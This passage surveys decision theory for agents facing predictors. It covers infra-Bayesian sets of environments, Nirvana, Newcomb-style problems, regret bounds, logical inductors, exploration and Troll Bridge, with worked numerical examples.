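the minimum, over all ν in the set, of π's expected reward in ν

In odd rounds, the agent scores 1 by naming 0. In even rounds, naming either bit scores 0 in the worst case, so the agent abstains and scores 0.3. It averages 0.65 in every environment in the set, including the one that counters it. If it can toss a coin the device can't predict, it can guarantee an average of 0.5 in even rounds and 0.75 overall. The set has a very short description, even though some of its environments need far more computation than the agent has.

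*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how many go to the beach and how many to the cinema, partly because the drivers react to the lights. A set of environments can fix the total and leave the split open. Suppose there are 600 trips. Under one setting, each beach driver waits 20 seconds and each cinema driver 10, and under another, everyone waits 14. The worst case for the first setting is a total wait of 12,000 seconds, when everyone goes to the beach. The total for the second is always 8,400 seconds, so the agent chooses the second.

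The theory usually requires these sets to be convex and closed, which means they include every mixture of their members and every limit of a sequence of members. This requirement doesn't change the agent's choices. The expected reward in a mixture of two environments lies between the expected rewards in each, so adding mixtures never lowers the minimum.

### The guarantee and its price

The agent can start with many sets, each with a prior probability, and the true environment may belong to several of them. In the example, suppose one set contains all environments, a second contains those that emit 0 in odd rounds, and a third contains only the environment that emits 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds. Their worst-case averages are 0.3, 0.65 and 1. If the device alternates 0 and 1 in this way, it belongs to all three sets.

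If the class is learnable, an agent that discounts later rewards only slightly does at least about as well in the long run as it could guarantee by knowing any one of the true sets. In this example, its average reward approaches 1. If the device counters the agent in even rounds, only the first two sets are true, and the guaranteed average is 0.65.

The true environment must still belong to one of the agent's sets. A designer can always meet this condition by including the set of all environments, but that set guarantees only 0.3. A narrower set guarantees more but is more likely to leave out the true environment. The condition is easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, since a set can specify one regularity and leave the rest of the world unspecified.

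Some readers object that worst-case choice is too cautious, because an agent that allows for every possible environment would act as if it lived in the worst one. Giving the agent several sets partly answers this objection, since it can still use a narrow set that contains the true environment even when a broader set does too. But if the environment is more favourable than the agent's sets guarantee, the agent may never take advantage of that.

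Kosoy illustrates this caution with the *Ellsberg paradox*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally, but pay less for either bet on the second urn. No prior explains this, because a Bayesian agent's values for the two bets on an urn must add up to $100. If a set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the second urn is worth $40 in the worst case.

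An agent with this set refuses to pay $45 for either bet on its own, although buying both would cost $90 and return $100 for certain. It avoids this mistake if it compares whole policies, because buying both bets earns $10 even in the worst case.

### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong. The agent may be unable to calculate the prediction, but only two predictions are possible, so two environments are enough. In one, the predictor expected one-boxing and filled the box, and in the other, it expected two-boxing and left the box empty.

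If the agent judges each action by its minimum payoff over these two environments, it would still take both boxes, as action-conditioned agents usually do. Two-boxing has a worst case of 1,000, while one-boxing has a worst case of 0, when the box is empty. But one-boxing with an empty box would require the predictor to have been wrong.

Kosoy and Appel therefore add an imaginary observation called *Nirvana*, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward. Each environment produces Nirvana when the agent's action contradicts the prediction:

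| Policy | "Predicted one-boxing" | "Predicted two-boxing" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An infinite value is never the minimum when another value is finite, so Nirvana removes the inconsistent cases from the minimum and the agent one-boxes. The agent gains nothing by aiming for Nirvana, because each policy also has a consistent prediction with a finite reward.

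Each environment only compares the agent's action with a fixed prediction, so it is an ordinary action-conditioned environment. In a longer problem, the set contains one environment for each policy the predictor might expect, so ten yes-or-no decisions require 1,024 environments. One of these matches the agent's policy, but the agent doesn't need to know in advance which one.

The theory considers only deterministic policies. This restriction matters because an agent that tossed a coin to decide would contradict either prediction half the time. Both columns would then be infinite, and the agent would prefer the coin.

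Kosoy and Appel also considered making Nirvana worth the maximum reward of 1 in every later round. This simplifies the mathematics but doesn't remove every wrong prediction. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1, and a wrong prediction lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 but is revealed with probability 0.01. Finite Nirvana adds at most 0.01 to the expected reward, so the wrong prediction is still the worst case. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, any positive probability of reaching it is enough to keep the wrong prediction from being the worst case.

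### Whether Nirvana puts the answer in by hand

Nirvana follows from a natural translation between two kinds of hypothesis, though it can look like a device added to get the desired answer. A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's policy as an input and gives the possible results. A *third-person* hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent, and has no separate input for what the agent does.

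A third-person hypothesis for Newcomb's problem contains two possible histories. In the first, the box is full and the agent one-boxes, and in the second, the box is empty and the agent two-boxes. To find the result of one-boxing, you update on the agent one-boxing, which rules out the second history. The update has to give the ruled-out history the highest possible value, as Nirvana does, so that it has no effect on a worst-case choice.

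The translation explains why contradictions should count as the best outcome rather than the worst. It doesn't show that the predictor is accurate, because the third-person hypothesis assumes this by excluding histories with a wrong prediction. The designer still has to decide whether that assumption is justified.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism distinguishes three kinds of hypothesis by what they describe and how the agent's policy can affect the result:

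| Kind | What it describes | How the policy can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Environments that respond to actions | Only through the actions the agent takes |
| Pseudocausal | Whole histories, of which the policy rules out some | Through what the agent does in any situation that occurs with positive probability |
| Acausal | Policies paired with histories | Also through what the agent would do in situations that never occur |

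In ordinary Bayesian theory, a probability distribution over histories reduces to a causal environment, so pseudocausal hypotheses add nothing. They do add something when hypotheses are sets of environments, because the agent can then make a bad history impossible by acting in a way that contradicts it. Adding Nirvana translates a pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, as in the Newcomb table.

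In a later version of the theory, the test is whether a problem is *pseudocausal*, meaning that it has an optimal policy π* such that every worse policy has a positive probability of taking an action that π* would not take. If a problem is not pseudocausal, then for every optimal policy, some worse policy differs from it only in situations that the worse policy never reaches.

The ordinary Newcomb problem passes the test. One-boxing is optimal, and an agent that two-boxes visibly does something else.

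In a variant of this problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the second one full always finds it empty, so the agent never reaches the situation in which its policy differs from the optimal one.

The table gives the four policies, with the predictor's actual response and the worst case when the set has an environment for each possible prediction:

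| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Actual payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take one | Take both | 0 | 0 |
| Take both | Take one | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the third policy, if the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when the second is full, it leaves that box empty. The agent then takes both, which is consistent with the prediction, and gets 1,000. Because the agent never sees the second box full, it cannot contradict the prediction, so Nirvana never occurs and the wrong prediction is still included when taking the minimum. The agent is therefore indifferent between the last two policies, although one pays 1,000 times as much as the other.

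Transparency alone doesn't cause the failure. Suppose the predictor instead leaves the second box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing that box *empty*. The best policy is to take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full, which pays 1,001,000. Every worse policy leads to a visibly different action, so this version is pseudocausal and the agent finds the best policy.

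A small chance of error can also fix the first version. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, it still fills the box by mistake 1 percent of the time. An agent that would take only the full box then contradicts this prediction with probability 0.01. Because Nirvana's reward is infinite, that probability is enough to rule out the wrong prediction as the worst case, and the policy's worst case becomes 1,000,000. Always taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

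Another way Kosoy and Appel represent acausal problems with a perfect predictor is to give contradictions in unreached situations a probability that is above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Even this probability triggers infinite Nirvana, so the method removes wrong predictions that the agent never gets the chance to contradict.

### The fuzzy version

The later version replaces infinite reward with missing probability. It measures losses from 0 to 1 instead of rewards, so the agent minimizes its highest expected loss. A *contribution* is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. The missing probability is the probability of a logical contradiction, and it adds no loss.

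A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains zero. If a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one. Membership can be a matter of degree, so this version of the theory is called fuzzy. A distribution belongs to the set to degree 0.6 if 0.6 is the largest number by which it can be multiplied to give a contribution in the set.

To model a predictor, the fuzzy version repeats a problem over many episodes:

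1. At the start of each episode, the predictor may expect any policy.
2. While the agent's actions match the prediction, the observations have the probabilities that the problem specifies for that policy.
3. If an action contradicts the prediction, all the remaining probability disappears.
4. At the end of the episode, the prediction is open again.

Suppose the loss in Newcomb's problem is 0 for receiving 1,000,000 and 1 for receiving 1,000. The highest expected loss is then 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

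In the blackmail problem, an agent's house has a 1 percent chance of having termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the agent will do. The blackmailer writes a letter claiming that either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if this claim is true.

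An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, so it expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when there are termites and expects to lose $10,000. These are also the worst-case expected losses in the fuzzy model, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. An evidential agent pays once it has the letter, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites.

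In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The policy of paying is worth an expected 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Causal and evidential agents both refuse after seeing heads, because paying at that point only loses them $100.

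| Problem | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential agent that gives no probability to wrong predictions, and one critic suggested that the two are the same. They differ in counterfactual mugging because an infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of the reward expected in the branches that didn't happen.

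In the version with Nirvana, after heads each environment carries its probability of heads, 0.5, and its contribution from tails, which is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 if the predictor expected payment and 0 if it expected refusal. If the predictor expected payment, paying is worth 5,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 and refusing leads to Nirvana. If it expected refusal, paying leads to Nirvana and refusing is worth 0. The agent prefers to pay, as it did before the toss.

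In the transparent-box problem with finite losses, a predictor that makes occasional mistakes has to appear many times. Losses here run from 0 for receiving 1,001,000 to 1 for receiving nothing. In a single episode, taking only the full box and taking both boxes have the same worst case, as long as the agent takes both when the second box is empty.

An agent that takes only the full box becomes more likely to contradict the wrong prediction as the number of episodes grows. If the error rate is 1 percent, the probability that a wrong prediction made in every episode goes uncontradicted for 100 episodes is 0.37. After 1,000 episodes it is about 0.00004. The worst-case average loss of this policy approaches 0.001, equivalent to receiving 1,000,000 per episode. Always taking both boxes has an average loss of 0.99.

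These results illustrate a general theorem. If a problem is pseudocausal, the lowest worst-case loss in its fuzzy model converges to the best policy's loss on the real problem as the agent's discounting of later episodes approaches zero. Policies that become optimal for the model in this limit also become optimal for the problem. So if an agent's hypothesis class contains the fuzzy model of Newcomb's problem and the agent learns to do nearly as well as the model allows, it must come to one-box.

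### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

Missing probability also helps with an agent's beliefs about untried actions, such as the belief that kept the evidential agent on its island. Suppose a fuzzy hypothesis gives probability 0.999 to staying and 0.001 to jumping into the water and sinking, with a loss of 0.5 for staying and 1 for drowning. Staying has an expected loss of 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.5. Jumping and then swimming contradicts both predicted histories, so all the probability disappears, the expected loss is 0, and the agent chooses to jump and swim. In general, a hypothesis can't keep the agent from an action just by giving that action a low probability.

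Supporters of the theory apply this rule to a similar problem, in which an agent avoids an action because it believes it would act that way only if a cosmic ray had damaged its hardware. The rule doesn't make the agent reckless about actions that really are dangerous, because a hypothesis can still count against an action by describing its consequences, though only in that way. If a hypothesis predicts that the agent will drown *whenever* it jumps, jumping has a loss of 1 under that hypothesis, and no contradiction removes that loss.

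### Learning which set is true

So far, the agent has known which set to use. Kosoy studies how it could learn the set in a *bandit* problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and observes an outcome. In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm has a fixed but unknown probability distribution over outcomes. *Imprecise bandits* replace this distribution with a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and the environment may choose any member of the set in each round.

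Kosoy measures learning by *regret*. Let V be the highest average reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew the true sets. Then

regret after N rounds = N × V − the agent's expected total reward in the worst allowed environment

Kosoy's algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Keep all hypotheses that still fit the data.
2. Find the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and choose its best arm.
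3. Repeat this arm until the average outcome can narrow down the remaining hypotheses substantially.
4. Discard the hypotheses that don't fit the average, and return to step 2.

The promise is the highest that the remaining hypotheses allow, so the agent loses little if it comes true. If it doesn't, the outcomes help rule out the hypothesis behind it.

Kosoy proves that the regret is at most about c√N, up to logarithmic factors. If c is 5, the average shortfall per round is at most about 0.5 after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 10,000. The constant c grows with the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses but doesn't depend on the number of arms. If the gap between the hypotheses is clear enough, the regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of N.

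The theorem requires each set to be defined by linear equations, as in the traffic example, where the expected numbers of beach and cinema trips have a fixed sum. Kosoy found that inequalities such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.7" often make learning much slower when the agent observes only its reward.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to more general convex sets. Its method for a finite class resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that wins money when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast lies far outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The bettor for a true hypothesis can't win more than this total, which limits the market's total error. The error in each round is a squared distance that ranges from 0 to 1. For 1,000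 hypotheses, the total error stays below about 12 with 99 percent probability, however long the interaction lasts. This is close to the bound for ordinary Bayesian updating.

A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the arm always gives 0.8, and the market's forecast is 0.9. The hypothesis's bettor wins nothing, because 0.9 is also at least 0.7. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market's reward forecast is too high.

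They also study problems with several steps per episode, in which the agent observes a state and each action leads to a set of possible next states and rewards. With H steps, S states, A actions and T episodes, their regret bound is approximately

H × √(S³AT)

Appel and Kosoy's bound grows with √T, where T is the number of episodes, while an earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T.

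Both works compare the agent with what it could guarantee, a less demanding standard than the best choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy defend this standard by citing a family of multi-step problems in which the lower bound on hindsight regret grows exponentially with episode length.

### Whether the regret bounds cover predictors

The bounds cover an environment that runs the agent's program, as long as the environment's responses stay within the true sets. The environment may react to the whole history and the agent's current action, so it can counter the agent as fully as those sets allow. The theory can therefore handle the countering device in the bit example as easily as any other source of even-numbered bits.

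Appel and Kosoy's framework also allows an "action" to be an entire policy for one episode. A hypothesis can then assign a separate set to each policy, so it can describe a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability q earns an average reward of 5 + 5q. An agent that treats q itself as the action can learn that q = 1 earns the most. The bound for multi-step problems doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the sets depend on states and actions, not on policies.

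Both works use only nonempty sets of ordinary distributions, without Nirvana or missing probability. The bounds therefore don't apply directly to the fuzzy model of Newcomb's problem, and the theorem about pseudocausal problems doesn't supply a learning algorithm.

If an agent's choices affect later episodes, it can also have low regret and still earn far less than it could. Suppose a predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round, and the agent treats each round as a separate episode. Its set of environments has to allow for a full or an empty box whatever it does now, so one-boxing guarantees 0 and two-boxing guarantees 1,000. An agent that always two-boxes has no regret, but it averages 1,000 per round when it could have averaged 1,000,000 by always one-boxing.

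The designer can reduce this loss by making the episodes longer. If an episode lasts ten rounds, the policy with the best guaranteed payoff is to one-box nine times and two-box in the last round. Even if the first box is empty in that last round, this pays 9,001,000 per episode, or about 900,000 per round.

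## Letting the agent learn to predict itself with logical induction

An agent that uses a set of environments can leave its predictor's behaviour open. If the agent instead wants a definite probability for what the predictor will do, its uncertainty is usually logical, because the predictor's program and inputs determine the output but the agent may not have time to calculate it.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, this follows from basic arithmetic, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. They construct a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to all sentences in a formal language and revises them as it computes for longer. The sentences can be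 about the output of any program, including the agent's own.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

A logical inductor works like a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on day n is the inductor's probability for the sentence on that day, and traders can buy or sell at that price. A separate program outputs more theorems every day.

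A *trader* is a rule that decides how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the prices so far. It is *efficient* if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not" gives a value for the trader's holdings. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

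Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has paid at most $5 by then. Every share is worth $1 from that day on, so after 1,000 days the trader has gained $500. The gain keeps growing without limit, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a theorem shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved on its own. If a share pays $1 when its sentence is true, a trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each has paid $5 for shares worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would measure whether sentences are provable rather than whether they are true.

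Garrabrant and colleagues set the prices in two steps each day:

1. Combine a growing list of traders into one large trader, with a limit on how much each of them can lose.
2. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true.

The large trader therefore gains at most $1 over all time. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist if each trader's orders change continuously with the prices.

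### A guarantee without a true hypothesis

Grain-of-truth results require a hypothesis that gives a probability to everything that happens, but a trader in logical induction can bet on a single pattern and ignore the rest. Suppose a trader knows only that a program can't output both 0 and 1. If the prices of "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" add up to $1.10, the trader sells both and gains at least 10 cents. If this kept happening, the trader would exploit the market, so the prices must come to fit the pattern, often long before anyone could run the programs.

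The guarantee covers only patterns that an efficient trader can use, but it can still give an agent useful beliefs about predictors the agent has no time to run. For example, if a sequence of programs can be written down quickly and all of them eventually stop, then the price on day n of "program n stops" approaches $1, however long the programs take.

### "My price today is below 80 cents"

A logical inductor is a program, so another program can counter its forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues study this with a sentence for each day n:

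χₙ: "the price of χₙ on day n is below p"

With p = 1/2, these sentences work the same way as the countering environment in the prediction argument, which emits 1 exactly when the forecast for a 1 is below 1/2.

If p = 0.8, a price of 79 cents makes the sentence true, and a buyer gains 21 cents. A price of 81 cents makes it false, and a seller gains 81 cents. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents would profit at any price. But a trader whose orders change continuously with the price must neither buy nor sell at some point in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n converges to p.

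But the price can't always stay on the same side of 80 cents. Suppose it is just below 80 cents on a fraction f of days. The sentence is true on those days, so someone who buys one share every day pays about 80 cents and receives f dollars on average. Buying every day is profitable if f stays above 0.8, and selling every day is profitable if f stays below it. The fraction of true sentences therefore keeps returning to about 0.8, and the price stays so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

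When a machine does the opposite of whatever a reflective oracle answers, the oracle randomizes its answer at the threshold. Reflective oracles and logical inductors both rely on a fixed-point theorem, and both put the forecast at the point where neither answer has an advantage. The logical inductor's price is deterministic, but it looks random to traders who lack the time to calculate it. Neither method makes the outcome predictable, and with p = 1/2 the logical inductor still loses about one bit per day.

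### Where self-prediction stops

A logical inductor also learns about its own prices in less paradoxical cases. Given a sequence of sentences such as "today's price of this share is between 60 and 70 cents", it eventually assigns high probability to the true ones and low probability to the false ones, except when the price is very close to a boundary. Its current prices also come to match its expectations of its later prices.

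All these results hold only in the limit or on average. You can change the prices on any finite number of days and the market will still be a logical inductor, so the criterion guarantees nothing about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on convergence as poor and the algorithm as impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

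### Choosing between $5 and $10

You can build an agent that uses a logical inductor, though the inductor itself doesn't make decisions. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant described two obstacles to building such an agent, one of which concerns actions the agent doesn't take.

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 each day. It uses its logical inductor to compute the expected reward given "I take the $5" and given "I take the $10", and takes the $5 only if the first is higher. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors, this agent ends up taking the $5 every day.

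The market sets these expectations through conditional bets, which are cancelled if the condition is false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that taking the $5 would bring $5 and that taking the $10 would bring nothing. The agent takes the $5, so the trader's bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are cancelled. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Other traders may know that taking the $10 would bring $10, but they can't win the rich trader's money because the agent never takes the action that would settle the bet.

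The proof-based agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe takes the $5 because of Löb's theorem. The market-based agent takes it because of how its traders' wealth was distributed at the start, much as a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from trying a button. You could avoid the error in this example by fixing the price of every proven sentence at $1, since the agent can easily prove what each action pays. But this doesn't help when the agent has to learn the rewards from experience.

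### Exploring at random

The usual remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, which keeps testing its estimates. Suppose it takes the less attractive action with probability 0.01. When it prefers the $10, it loses 0.01 × $5, or 5 cents, per round on average. If the rich trader has $200 and loses $10 whenever the agent takes the $10, the trader runs out of money after 20 such rounds, or about 2,000 rounds in total. The agent then learns to take the $10.

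In Garrabrant's version of exploration, the agent doesn't need a coin because it takes any action whose price has fallen below 1 cent, which means the market thinks the agent has less than a 1 percent chance of taking it. Once the agent prefers the $10, "I take the $5" is true exactly when its price is below 1 cent, so it behaves like the self-referential sentence with p = 0.01. The price stays close to 1 cent, and the agent takes the $5 at most about once in a hundred rounds, at times that efficient traders can't predict.

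The exploration rounds must be unpredictable. If the agent explored in every hundredth round, the rich trader could stay out of the market in rounds 100, 200 and 300 and make its false bets in all the others, so it would never lose money. The agent would learn that the $10 is valuable in every hundredth round but would still believe that it is worthless the rest of the time.

The agent can still make irreversible mistakes. If it takes an available disastrous action with probability 0.01 each round, it has a 63 percent chance of taking that action within 100 rounds.

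### Predictors that respond to exploration

An exploring agent may take an action because it expects a high reward or because its exploration rule requires it. If a predictor distinguishes between these cases, the agent learns the wrong value for the action. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 5, while action B gives 10 if the agent chooses it deliberately and 0 if the agent is exploring. An agent that starts out preferring A tries B only while exploring, so it values B at 0. It averages 4.95 per round, but could average 9.95 by usually choosing B.

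The same thing can happen with a predictor that shares the agent's beliefs. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes either $5 or $10 and also receives $100 × q, where q is the market's probability that it takes the $5.

| What the agent usually takes | q | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.01 | $9.95 + $1 = $10.95 |
| $5 | 0.99 | $5.05 + $99 = $104.05 |

The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so in any round q is the same whichever action the agent takes. Taking the $10 therefore always appears worth $5 more, and the agent ends up in the first row. This fits Hoang's condition for two-boxing, since the predictor has no more information about the choice than the agent does. If a stronger predictor could predict exploration, taking the $5 would be worth $105 and taking the $10 only $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5.

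Exploration also undermines cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, much as independent errors do between copies. If an opponent tries to copy the agent's moves but is only about as powerful as the agent, it can't foresee the agent's random defections, so the agent gets 5 instead of 3 when it makes them. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both get 1.

### Troll Bridge

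In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem in which the environment punishes exploration itself, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for not crossing. If it crosses for a bad reason, such as exploration, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An agent that crosses only when exploring therefore gets −10 every time it crosses. It learns to expect −10 from crossing, which is correct for every crossing it makes, so it never crosses deliberately, even though it would get 10 if it did.

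The problem can arise without exploration too. In a version based on logic, the agent acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The argument in *Troll Bridge* runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses even though it can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. According to its program, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to something better.
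3. Peano arithmetic then proves two different rewards for the same action, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and the reward really is −10.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, and it stays where it is.

Some readers think the agent is right, because anyone who knew its program and saw it cross could conclude that its logic was inconsistent. Critics reply that this is a sound inference for an observer but a bad way for the agent to evaluate its own options. They compare the agent to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by endangering the queen, but mistakenly rejects the move because only poor players endanger their queens and a poor player would fail to complete the checkmate. The criticism is stronger when the agent uses probabilities,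 because it could cross as a calculated risk, yet the argument makes it practically certain that crossing would cause an explosion.

*Passing Troll Bridge* proposes a modified logical inductor that seems to let the agent cross. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders can make a riskless profit by buying a proven sentence for less than $1, so they can bet enough to push its price to $1. This is how a proof that crossing is bad convinces the agent. The modified version limits how much traders can bet, so a proof may not be enough to convince the agent, and the argument from Löb's theorem can fail. The modification works only with a suitable choice of initial traders, and one step remains unproved. The paper calls it "horribly hacky" and predicts that a real solution will not use exploration at all.

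### Testing the rewards that hypotheses promise

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid estimating the rewards of actions the agent doesn't take. In their theory, each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an option and gives its own estimate of the reward. It must meet two conditions:

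- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have test results that justify rejecting it. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests, and this sum must fall without limit in the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

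In the choice between $5 and $10, suppose $10 counts as a reward of 1. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is always correct, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1, and the agent must earn 1 on average to avoid overestimating. It therefore takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, or its balance if that is lower. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward. Each account also gets a small allowance, for example 1/n in round n for the first hypothesis on the list and less for those further down.

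Suppose the first hypothesis promises 1 for taking the $5, which actually pays 0.5. Another hypothesis promises 0.9 for taking the $10 and has enough money to bid that much. The first hypothesis loses 0.5 each time it wins, so if it starts with a balance of 3, it can bid only 0.5 after five wins. Its allowance eventually lets it win again, but each wait is longer than the last. If it wins in round 1,000, its next win comes at about round 1,500. Between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000 it wins about 17 times, whereas an agent with a fixed exploration rate of 0.01 would take the $5 about 10,000 times.

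### What this agent does with predictors and opponents

Oesterheld and colleagues apply their theory to a countering environment with two options. The safe option always pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. In this theory, only the rewards the agent actually receives matter, and the risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" is always accurate, so the agent learns to take the safe option almost every time.

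For the same reason, the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem, provided the box is full whenever it one-boxes. The box must be full even when the agent one-boxes to test a hypothesis, so the result may fail if the predictor can't foresee these tests.

An agent that can randomize independently of its environment could instead try to minimize its regret, the difference between the best option's value and its own reward. Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring agents to minimize regret, and show that doing so can reduce an agent's earnings in another version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing is worth p/4 more. An agent that always two-boxes has no regret but earns only 0.25, while one that always one-boxes has a regret of 0.25 but earns 0.75.

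When two of these agents play each other, they can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each can guarantee 1 by defecting, so they can settle on cooperation and get 3 each. In the proof, the players set aside some rounds in which one player tests tempting hypotheses while the other defects. Testing the hypothesis "defect and get 5" therefore yields only 1, and each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 4.

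The players in the proof choose the testing rounds together, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that separately designed agents will achieve it. The theorem also allows much worse outcomes, in which each player gets barely more than 1.

The theory's guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the agent aims only for the reward in the current round. The diagonal argument would still apply if the agent considered every hypothesis that runs within some time limit and ran within that limit itself. One hypothesis could then run the agent, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option.

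The agent therefore needs more time than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as you like, whereas the factor for AIXItl is about 2^l. However, the agent then adds new hypotheses just as slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with added randomization could be used to build agents that satisfy their theory.

### When the agent knows something its predictor doesn't

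Garrabrant's other obstacle arises even if the agent knows the outcome of every action. The agent sees a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then takes $5 or $10. A powerful predictor doesn't know the bit but can work out what the agent would do after seeing either value. If the bit is 1 and the predictor concludes that the agent would have taken the $5 after seeing 0, the agent receives an extra $100.

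| After seeing 0 | After seeing 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take $10 | Take $10 | $10 |
| Take $5 | Take $10 | $57.50 |

After seeing 0, the agent has nothing to gain from taking the $5. After seeing 1, it can't change what it would have done after seeing 0. So it takes the $10 in both cases, although before seeing the bit it would have wanted to commit to the policy in the second row. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. It's easier to hide that you know something if you behave the same way when you don't know it, even though this sometimes leaves you worse off.

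A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by choosing its policy using the prior it had before it saw the bit. But if the bit is the result of a calculation, a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, because its earlier prices are only cruder estimates made with less computation.

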